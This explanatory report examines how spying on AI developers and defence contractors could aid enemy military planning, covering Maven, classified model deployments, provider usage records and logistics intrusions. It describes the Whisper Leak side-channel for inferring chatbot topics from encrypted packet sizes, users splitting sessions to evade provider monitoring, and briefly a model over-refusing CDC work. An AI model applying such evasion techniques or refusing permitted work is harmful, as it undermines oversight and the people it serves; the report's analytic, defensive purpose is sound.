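# How Spying on AI Developers and Defence Contractors Can Inform an Enemy's Military Planning

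## Military use of commercial AI and the spying it attracts

Armed forces buy much of their artificial intelligence from private companies. The US military, whose practice is the best documented, uses commercial software to sort intelligence, track supplies and propose targets, and some of that software runs on the same AI models that the public uses. The companies that build and run it learn a good deal about their military customer. Foreign intelligence services want that knowledge because it can help their own industry copy the technology or help their armed forces prepare to fight the military that uses it. The second use, which is the subject here, doesn't require a factory or engineers who can rebuild the system, because a planner only has to know what the other side can see, how fast it can act and what makes it fail.

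### One system and its suppliers

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon launched its forerunner, Project Maven, in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone video frame by frame, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts. Google was the first AI contractor, but it let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 of its employees signed an open letter against the work in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had worked for intelligence agencies from its beginnings, later took Google's place. Maven has since grown from a video tool into a platform that commanders use to find targets, compare ways of striking them and track the results. NATO adopted it in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

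Palantir is the software integrator, combining sensor feeds, intelligence reports and other suppliers' programs in one interface. According to a Marine Corps message in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, the government owns the platform and its data, and the contractor operates it. The Pentagon has raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

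Maven includes a language model from an AI developer. For the first months of 2026 this was Anthropic's Claude, which let users question Maven in ordinary language. Maven also contains computer-vision models that detect objects in drone video. Both kinds of model run on a cloud provider's computers. When Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, Amazon's cloud division was the third partner. The Pentagon's 2022 general cloud contract divides work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

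Data suppliers provide some of the inputs. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, signed contracts in 2022 with the commercial imaging companies Maxar, Planet and BlackSky to add their pictures to its own. Weapon makers such as RTX, which builds the Tomahawk cruise missile, form the last layer. Some companies work in more than one layer. In October 2026, Anduril, best known for its drones, announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for a new Army command system, and Palantir's software forms part of that system's data layer.

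### How a model reaches a classified network

The US military keeps separate networks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and Maven runs on all three. Secret questions cannot go through a developer's public website, so the developer and its partners install the model on servers that the government has approved for that level of secrecy, and the questions and answers stay there. Claude was installed this way in late 2024, through a Palantir platform approved up to "secret". Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that, by public accounts, it was the first large language model to work inside classified systems.

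Approval can take up to 18 months, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). For unclassified work, staff have a portal called GenAI.mil, which offers Google's Gemini and, more recently, models from OpenAI and xAI. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can run these open-weight models on their own machines, which avoids some of the dependence on the developer. Adapting a model to secret material is harder. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. The department has asked Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate.

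This arrangement limits what a developer knows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the war's most criticised strike, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. A spy inside an AI developer might therefore obtain the model's weights and a list of its weaknesses, but find little evidence of any military operation.

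### Suggesting targets and choosing them

In AI-assisted targeting, software finds, identifies or ranks possible targets, and a person decides whether to strike. In autonomous targeting, a weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023, makes nearly the same distinction.

Maven assists human decision-makers. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that "responsibility always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has also said that humans make the final decisions on what to attack and when.

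The strength of that authority depends on how long the human has to review each target. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, raised this point with Scientific American about Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that reportedly generate very long target lists for a human to approve. Asaro said the systems fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon but still automate the choosing of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar complaint about American practice, saying in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small".

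An enemy only has to fool the software of an autonomous weapon. Against an assisted weapon, the deception must also get past a human check, unless the person checking has no time to do it properly.

### Maven in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by Stanley's count, 13,000 in 38 days. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is a vendor's figure, and in April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven was performing in the war.

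According to a BBC report carried in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to call up satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible military targets. Officials also often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, according to US defence officials cited in UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*.

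Logistics is the newer use and, by the Pentagon's account, the weaker one. Maven already takes in supply data, and Stanley wants to extend it to cover procurement, back to the earliest suppliers, so that the department can prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. At the September conference he said that the military is very good at using data tactically but not at connecting its supply chains. He has also said that the war exposed a need for a better view of munitions stocks, and both remarks are publicly available to foreign analysts.

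Some basic facts are in dispute, including which model was running. The Pentagon had decided to drop Anthropic after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources, who included former officials and contractors, said that Claude was still in Maven in late September and that the department was still using it in operations against Iran. On 5 October a Pentagon official said that all use had ceased. Days later Sankar told CBS that models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, had taken over. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown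 University, says that models deep inside a system are "not just plug and play", which is a reason to find the account of a slower switch plausible.

The gravest dispute concerns Minab, a city in southern Iran, where two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school on the first day of the war and killed about 120 children. The Pentagon has not released its findings. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the site had once belonged to a military compound and that the main targeting database still listed it as one. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) explains that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale intelligence, according to the officials in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel,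 dated imagery*. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data, and Sankar calls Bloomberg's version inaccurate and thinks human error likely. None of the reporting shows that software chose the school on its own. If the officials are right, Maven passed on an old error without a warning. Militaries normally try to keep such information about their systems from their enemies, but here journalists published it.

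It is also unclear how much the speed achieved. The list of targets was mostly exhausted by July, and Iran was still striking US forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the pace of strikes for progress towards victory. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that AI had reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, where the US military tried out early versions of Maven.

### Stealing to copy and spying to plan

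An intelligence service collects information that its government wants and others would rather keep to themselves, then checks it, interprets it and passes it to decision-makers. It may recruit sources, break into computers, intercept messages, buy data or read what is public. Most states also have services that guard against foreign spies, a task known as counterintelligence.

Much of the public alarm about AI and espionage concerns copying. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese distillation of American models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another in order to get a model with similar abilities.

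A few weeks later, the security company Proofpoint described a campaign with a different aim. Hackers whom Proofpoint links to China posed as a former White House official and invited American AI policy experts to join projects, then led them to websites that steal passwords. They approached fewer than ten people, who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. NTV's *Çinli hackerlar NASA ve Senato'dan sonra şimdi de yapay zeka uzmanlarının peşinde* (2026) reports that Proofpoint believes the hackers were more interested in how Washington makes policy than in technology. Such intelligence helps a government plan politically, and military planners use intelligence in the same way, though they need answers to different questions.

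The same stolen file can often serve both purposes. Engineers can use the design of a missile's seeker to build another one, and an air-defence officer can use it to work out what the seeker cannot distinguish. A copied design stays useful after the owner discovers the theft, but knowledge of a weakness or a schedule loses most of its value once the owner fixes the weakness or changes the schedule. A service that spies in order to plan therefore has a stronger reason to stay hidden, and its successes are less likely to become public. This may be part of why there is so little public evidence that anything taken from an AI developer has shaped a military operation. Another possible reason is that this has hardly happened yet.

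### Who collects on whom

Google said in February 2026 that over two years it had seen more espionage against the defence and aerospace industry from groups linked to China than from any other state's hackers, according to California Insider's *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*. In August 2026 US authorities seized internet domains of QTFY, a hacking group whose targets included defence contractors. Court documents list China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army among its paying clients.

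Russia and Iran usually come next. In its *Press release by DoW* (2026), the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, listed 130 academic and research institutions in China, Russia and Iran that it considers likely to divert US-funded research. North Korea is mentioned mainly for placing workers in Western companies under false identities. Some accounts add Gulf states, which are friendly to Washington and eager for US technology. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

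China's foreign ministry routinely rejects such accusations. It says China opposes all hacking, and it accuses the United States of hacking on a larger scale.

American officials openly acknowledge spying on China. William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2024 that the agency had more than doubled the share of its budget devoted to China over the previous two years. In May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, opened a public account on the messaging app WeChat in 2023 and uses it to warn Chinese companies and citizens about foreign spies. Western sources dominate the public record because Western governments, companies and courts publish more, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to which side collects more intelligence.

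### The American figures and their limits

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at companies "cleared" to handle classified material, publishes the most regular count of suspected foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology. The companies must report suspicious contacts, such as an odd request for a consultation, and the agency decides which ones look like such attempts. In fiscal year 2025 it received just over 22,000 reports and identified about 2,900 incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). A year earlier it had found more than 2,700 incidents in about 32,000 reports.

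Reports fell by nearly a third while incidents rose slightly, so the share of reports that became incidents rose from about one in twelve to about one in eight. Companies may have sent in fewer irrelevant reports, or the agency may have sorted them differently. The totals alone do not show which explanation is right, or that foreign interest fell.

Comparisons over longer periods are even less reliable because the agency's definitions have changed. For fiscal 2018 it counted 6,026 reports, including only contacts that showed at least an even chance that someone had sought unauthorised access, according to DCSA's *FY19 Annual Targeting US Technologies*. In 2025 an agency official said that 30,000 contacts a year yield "4,000 or 5,000 credible reports", according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. That number of credible reports is well above the number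 of incidents in either of the last two annual reports.

Approaches to experts, through invitations to consult, review papers or speak at conferences, made up 28 percent of incidents and replaced job applications as the leading method. Email was the most common channel, at 30 percent. According to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* (2026), electronics replaced software among the three technology categories that foreigners pursued most, though AI-enabled software and restricted satellite imagery were also targets. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48 percent of the reporting and the Near East for 19 percent. These regional figures don't show which governments, if any, were responsible. The agency's Near East includes Iran, Israel and the Arab Gulf states, and in several regions the collectors were most often commercial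 entities, which may have been working for a state or for themselves.

These statistics count only the attempts that somebody noticed. They also leave out approaches to companies without a security clearance, however much those companies know about their military customers. The published totals do not separate attempts to copy a technology from attempts to learn how to defeat it.

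## What AI developers and contractors know that a military planner would want

*Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (February 2022), a joint advisory by the FBI, the NSA and CISA, warned that hackers working for the Russian state had spent at least two years breaking into cleared US defence contractors. The hackers targeted large and small companies. In some cases they kept their access for six months or more and regularly copied emails and files. The victims worked for the armed services and intelligence agencies on subjects that included missiles, targeting and logistics.

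The agencies said the stolen material, though unclassified, gave Russia "significant insight" into when the United States would develop and deploy weapons, vehicle specifications and plans for communications networks. The government publishes many contract awards, but employees' emails to one another and to their government customers add progress reports and details about funding and technology. In one break-in in 2021, the hackers took hundreds of documents about a company's products, its relationships with other countries, and its internal personnel and legal matters.

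The agencies said that adversaries "may be able to" use such material to adjust their own military plans and priorities, speed up their own technical development, inform their foreign-policy makers of American intentions, and find people to recruit. Only the second of these uses amounts to copying. The agencies wrote this eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine, and they gave no example of a plan that Russia had changed.

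AI developers hold some of the same material, along with some that an ordinary contractor lacks.

| Holding | Who usually has it | What an enemy planner could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | AI developers, and whoever hosts a copy for the military | How the model responds to any input the enemy wants to try |
| Training and fine-tuning data | AI developers, contractors that build vision models, data suppliers | What the system can recognise and what it has never seen |
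| Test results and known failures | AI developers, software integrators, military testers | When users cannot rely on the system |
| Usage records | Whoever runs the servers | What staff are working on, and when |
| Delivery schedules and contract volumes | Weapon makers, logistics firms, subcontractors | What will arrive, when, and what is scarce |
| Product plans | AI developers and contractors | What the military may have next year but lacks today |
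| Staff lists and home addresses | Every employer | Whom to approach, follow or threaten |

### The model and its weaknesses

Conversations do not change a model's weights unless the developer later trains on them, so stolen weights would not contain the military's questions. But a thief could question the copied model without the provider watching and search for inputs that it misreads. The copy would be more useful the more closely it matched the version in service. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's ban on its products, the Pentagon had used a dedicated set of models called Claude Gov since March 2025. The weights of the public Claude would be a good but inexact guide to Claude Gov. An enemy can get open-weight models such as Nvidia's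 Nemotron without stealing them, although the military may have adapted its own copy.

Training data show what a model has learned to recognise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian project in which a small freelance team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, and trained the drones' vision model on combat footage from Ukraine. The team sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly" and put Russian systems on an exempt list. Anyone with those files would know which equipment the drones were meant to spare. American AI developers probably hold less material of this kind, because the Pentagon limits training with classified data. A contractor that builds a vision model for drones is likely to know more.

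Developers also know where their models fail. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote to the Pentagon's Emil Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits on military use came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Those conclusions are now public, but the detailed test results behind such a judgement would be more useful to an enemy because they would show which conditions produce the errors.

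### Schedules, plans and people

A contractor knows what the military has ordered, how much of it and for when. Much of this information is partly public, and foreign collectors gather the public part systematically. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking hacking group, probably based in Changsha, that ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to download material from websites, including contract postings on US military and government sites. In a separate case, a self-described defence intelligence writer in China used Claude to study foreign microwave weapons. The writer used public sources to estimate how likely each candidate company was to have supplied one microwave-generating device, which a stolen purchase order could have shown directly.

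Hackers can steal several of these kinds of information from a single company. A Russian operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days the hackers worked out the system's design, parts list and suppliers, along with details of a product the company had not announced. A planner could use the design to look for blind spots and the supplier list to judge which deliveries matter most to production. Anthropic does not say whether the Russian armed forces used any of it.

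An AI developer's product plans include which models it will offer to the government and when. Prosecutors allege that a software engineer at OpenAI hid a recording device in one of the company's offices. Timothy Frudd of The Epoch Times reports that, according to the court complaint, staff often used the office for meetings about government work, commercial relationships, product plans and strategic decisions. The engineer faces charges but has not been convicted. The allegations do not show that a foreign government was behind the device or that any recording reached one.

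Contract negotiations also reveal intentions. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. From 4 December Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract terms. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memorandum requiring such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Someone reading Anthropic's mail in December could have learned of the demand weeks before the memorandum. As of January, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, which gives a rough idea of what the Pentagon wanted the model for.

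Staff lists help a spy choose whom to approach, and personnel files can contain details that recruiters look for, such as debts, family ties and home addresses. Anthropic found a China-based operation that used Claude to profile people with access to Uyghur military units in Syria. The profiles recorded financial stress, family separation and relatives still in Xinjiang, who could serve as leverage. That operation targeted an ethnic group, but a contractor's personnel department holds similar facts about its employees. Lists of names also have a more direct military use, as an Iranian case shows.

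### What usage records reveal

An AI service may store its users' prompts and the model's answers, along with which account sent each prompt, when, and how much each account uses the service. These records reveal a lot because users who want a good answer have to explain their aim and the obstacle, and they often paste in documents, code or coordinates. A model that helps with a month-long project may receive most of the project's contents, far more than the few words a user types into a search engine.

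Anthropic's September 2026 report is the fullest public demonstration of how much a developer can learn from its users' requests. Its investigators reconstructed dozens of operations, some by states, largely from what people had asked Claude to do. In one case, a user whom Anthropic links to Iran had compiled "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user had written a program to identify and track ships from open sources. The material included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, a list of public websites that revealed naval movements, and a roster of US personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. The user had also asked Claude to catalogue known security flaws in ships' satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial controls.

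Frudd's article describes this as the Iranian regime using Claude to track and target US Navy ships. Anthropic more narrowly calls the user "Iran-nexus" and describes recommendations and research, without saying that anyone used them to attack a ship. But the US Navy would have wanted Anthropic's records, which showed the sources an Iranian planner trusted to locate ships and the shipboard systems the planner considered vulnerable. The Navy could have responded by removing the captions, fixing the listed flaws or feeding false information into the sources. The same account had also worked on software for Iranian state surveillance, which helped to show whose interests its user served.

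Other cases revealed failures, targeting priorities and supply problems. In northern Yemen, a team used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it and returned within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. Militaries usually conceal such results. In China, a defence researcher used Claude to build software for choosing which radars, missile sites and command posts to jam or suppress first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot batteries and major air bases. The scenario is evidence of what the researcher considered worth attacking, though it is not a war plan. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek goods from Chinese suppliers, including oxygen systems for aircrew and several thousand space-grade solar wafers. Anyone reading those requests could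 tell what Russia's defence industry was struggling to buy directly.

In two further cases, military or defence-related data reached a company in a rival country without the user knowing. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights a Moonshot customer whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. The user submitted surveillance footage of one person, believing that Moonshot's Kimi model would analyse it. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded requests from a computer specialist working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. These requests contained working login details for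 a Russian government database, which anyone able to read Anthropic's records would also have had.

Anthropic is the source for all these reconstructions, and it competes with the Chinese companies it accuses. It attributes the recruitment operation in Syria to a Chinese state contractor with only low confidence, and says it had limited visibility into the Yemeni programme as a whole. Several users also split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Usage records are therefore incomplete, and investigators can misread them. Even so, Anthropic argues that AI providers are gaining a view of threats that governments lack.

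Someone who could read a provider's records of an American military customer could reconstruct American projects in the same way, with the advantage of already knowing who the customer was. How much they could read would depend on the contract. Some services promise not to store content after they have answered, so a thief who broke in later would find little of it. Records of accounts, times and volumes of use could still be informative. For example, a unit that suddenly triples its use of a model at night is probably busy with something.

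### Watching encrypted traffic

An outsider can learn some of this without breaking into the provider. Traffic analysis means studying who communicates with whom, when and how much, without reading the messages. Language models are unusually exposed to it because of the way they deliver their answers. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and most services send each piece as soon as it is ready so that the text appears progressively. The standard encryption on the web, TLS, hides the content of each piece but not its length:

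size of the encrypted piece = size of the original piece + a constant

Anyone watching the connection sees the size of each piece of text and the pauses between pieces. These depend on the answer, which depends on the question. The encryption works as intended, and the leak comes from sending the text in small pieces.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether a watcher could use this to detect a chosen topic. The watcher could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same wireless network, able to record traffic but not decrypt it. With the help of a language model, they wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, for up to 21,716 queries per model. They then trained three kinds of classifier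 to tell the two groups apart from sizes and timings alone, and tested them on versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target conversations. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent on a measure that reaches 100 only if the classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. Google's Gemini models, which send text in larger batches, scored between 82 and 84 percent, and Amazon's Nova models scored between 71 and 78 percent.

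A real watcher would face far more irrelevant traffic than the researchers did, so they also estimated detection with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the topic. For the same 17 models, they projected that a watcher could pick out a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This extrapolates from fewer than 12,000 background questions per model, and they advise reading it conservatively. Real networks are noisier than their test, but the classifiers improved with more data, and a watcher could observe one user over many conversations.

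The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI made fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece to disguise its size. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the score of one of the three classifiers from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the attack was probably no longer practical against this defence with current techniques, though better techniques could change that. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models they tested. Adding decoy packets also helped, but required two to three times as much traffic.

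The method can detect whether a conversation is about one topic, but it cannot recover any of the sentences. The watcher must choose the topic in advance and collect thousands of sample conversations for it with the same model. That would suit an intelligence service that already suspected, for example, that a headquarters had begun asking about a particular port. McDonald and Bar Or describe no case of anyone using the method outside their tests.

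### What leaves a classified network

The strongest objection to the idea that spying on AI developers can reveal military operations is that the developers may never see questions asked on classified networks. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has produced unusually good evidence of what a developer can see once its model is running on such a network.

The government had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing that the company could tamper with Claude during a war. In a March court filing, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, replied that staff could not log into a Pentagon system or read the prompts and other data that military users entered. The company could update the model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). AIChief adds that the filing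 described an "air-gapped" system, cut off from outside networks and managed by a third-party contractor. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told an appeals court in April that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch".

Anthropic had an interest in saying it had no access, since its defence depended on that. But the government had the opposite interest and examined the claim in court. By August the government had backed away from its assertion that Anthropic kept a back door, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the company's lack of access as undisputed. The court also accepted that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic's ban on certain uses was purely contractual, because the company had no technical means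 of enforcing it.

Claude Gov keeps one kind of usage record, a risk score that a monitor gives each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. An enemy who broke into Anthropic would therefore probably find no record of which targets Claude had helped to identify in Iran. Any stored prompts would be on the servers of the government, its cloud provider or the contractor running the platform. A spy would have to reach those servers, and a cloud provider or software integrator may serve many military customers at once.

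In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says that the Pentagon may use its models only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates. It says this will let it check independently that nobody crosses its limits, such as its ban on using the models to direct autonomous weapons. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also be "in the loop". These checks require some information about how the Pentagon uses the models, but OpenAI does not say what its software records, who can read the records or whether any of them leave the classified environment. The records may well stay there, where only cleared staff can see them, but a few OpenAI employees could still know more about military use than anyone at Anthropic did, which would make them more valuable to recruit.

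OpenAI's safeguards thus make secrecy harder to maintain, because a spy could steal the information a developer uses to check on its customer. A developer that can see nothing cannot leak military prompts, but it also cannot tell whether the customer is breaking the agreed rules.

Less is publicly known about the other suppliers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). It was unclear how the department would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Two months later a Senate letter, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Senator Warren's office, 2026), raised the lack of information given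 to Congress and the public about their use. Anthropic's lack of access therefore doesn't prove that the other developers also lack it.

Isolation also protects only the work done on isolated networks. Much military work is unclassified, and some of it involves controlled unclassified information, which agencies must protect under law or government policy although it is not secret. Defence contractors also use commercial AI for their own work. The court found that contractors supply the government with products that include Claude or that they built with Anthropic's technology. If their engineers use the ordinary commercial service, the developer may well have records of what they asked.

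A developer can learn much more about a customer outside the classified networks, as a civilian case shows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's staff. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government so the agency could use the model for its work. To do that, Anthropic had to know which customer was having trouble and what kind of work the model was refusing.

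## How logistics information is used in planning

Keeping a classified network off the internet does little to protect military supply, which runs mostly on unclassified systems. In 2013 the head of US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment around the world, estimated that such systems handled more than 90 percent of the Pentagon's deployment and distribution transactions, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*. Private companies owned many of these systems. Hauliers and airlines have to know what to collect, where to take it and by when, and the same information would be useful to an enemy planner.

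### Why supplies give away plans

Combat aircraft can cross an ocean in a day, but the fuel, bombs, spare parts and medical stores they need on arrival can take weeks to move. A government can limit knowledge of its decision to attack to a few people, but thousands have to carry out the preparations. The US armed forces have guidance on operations security (OPSEC), which means stopping an enemy from working out plans from visible activity. *OPSEC Survey Planning Phase*, from an older edition that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, warns that the "long lead time for some preparations gives early warning of forthcoming operations". Its examples include fuel stockpiles, supplies sent ahead of the troops and increased weapon and vehicle maintenance.

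The location and volume of fuel deliveries show where a force will operate and roughly how long it could keep going. Spare parts show how many of its vehicles or aircraft will work. The military's list in FAS's *OPSEC Indicators* therefore includes the availability of parts and visits by special repair teams. Medical supplies show whether commanders expect casualties. Blood is especially informative because refrigerated red cells keep for only about six weeks, so an army has little reason to send large amounts forward unless it may need them soon.

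An enemy that knows the supply schedule can disperse its forces before it is attacked, strike a port on the day the ammunition arrives, or attack while a unit is still waiting for parts. Learning that nothing is moving may be just as useful, because the enemy can then risk sending its forces somewhere else.

The United States depends on private carriers for much of this work. At the time of the Senate inquiry, private airlines provided more than 90 percent of the military's passenger capacity and more than a third of its bulk cargo capacity. Commercial ships carried 95 percent of its dry cargo in 2012. About 30 airlines belonged to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, whose members promise aircraft for emergencies in exchange for preference in peacetime military business. When the military calls up that fleet, airline schedulers, crews and ground staff also learn of the deployment.

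Some military preparations are visible without hacking. On 26 February 2026, two days before the attack on Iran, the Chinese company MizarVision posted photographs of the runway at Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean base that the United States leases from Britain. They showed fighters, refuelling tankers and heavy transport aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. Britain had at that point refused to let the United States use the base for the strikes, so the purpose of the aircraft was less clear than it seems now. A stolen cargo manifest would also have shown what the transports carried, who sent it and where it was going next.

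### What AI adds to military supply

Signs of a coming operation used to be scattered among repair logs at one base, parts orders at a manufacturer and sailing dates at a shipping line. Predictive maintenance software brings such records together. It compares sensor readings with repair histories to find which readings tend to come before a breakdown, then estimates which parts will fail and when. Supply software uses past consumption and planned activity to estimate what each unit will need.

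A thief who reached such a system would save most of the labour of collecting and combining records, and would also get the military's own forecast of its condition, which the separate records don't contain. Old orders for pumps might hint at a shortage, for example, but a forecast could give its date and size, such as a third of a transport fleet waiting for the same pump in March. The enemy would also inherit any errors in the forecast. The Pentagon's plan to extend Maven to procurement data would create a collection of this kind. In the documented thefts described below, hackers took ordinary business records or watched cameras, and none of the victims was identified as an AI developer.

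An enemy could also tamper with the same software. Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, warns in *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that false or altered data could lead maintenance software to rate a failing machine as healthy, or monitoring software to treat a suspicious pattern in supply data as routine. The enemy would first have to study how the system reaches its decisions, which is a task for spies. Pleasants reasons by analogy with Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit that learned how Ukraine's electricity grid worked and tripped its circuit breakers during a missile attack in October 2022. The grid's control software was not AI, and Pleasants gives no example of a similar attack on a military supply system.

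### Break-ins at US Transportation Command's contractors

A Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry, begun in April 2013 and published in 2014, found that hackers associated with the Chinese government had broken into the networks of Transportation Command's contractors at least 20 times between June 2012 and May 2013. The command knew of only two of these intrusions.

The cases the committee describes suggest what the hackers wanted. Between 2008 and 2010, the Chinese military stole emails, documents, passwords and source code from one contractor. It took flight details and email passwords from a company in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. In 2012, it got into several systems aboard a commercial ship that the command had hired for its logistics routes.

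Flight details and sailing routes could help China estimate how fast American forces would reach a crisis in Asia and by which route. Access to the computer networks could also help China delay those forces. Stealing information from a network takes similar skills to disrupting it. The Pentagon told Congress that Chinese military analysts regarded logistics as a weak point because it depends on precise coordination, and that Chinese doctrine favoured attacking an opponent's supply networks early in a conflict.

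Contractors, the FBI and military investigators gave the Senate Armed Services Committee good evidence of the theft, though the published version of its report leaves out a good deal. The committee was more cautious about the purpose, saying that such intrusions "could prove valuable" as a source of intelligence or as a foothold for later use. It cited no operation that had used the stolen material. China and the United States were not at war, so the hackers had no American deployment against China to anticipate.

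The most useful finding for a planner may be that the victims noticed so few of the intrusions, because a command that does not know its flight details have leaked has no reason to change them. The committee asked 11 contractors about intrusions in the first half of 2013, and eight knew of none. The other three reported 32, and attributed 11 of them to hackers who appeared to have government backing. The FBI and other agencies had learned of many break-ins but often did not know that the victim worked for Transportation Command, which did not give the FBI a list of its contractors until January 2014.

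### Aid shipments to Ukraine

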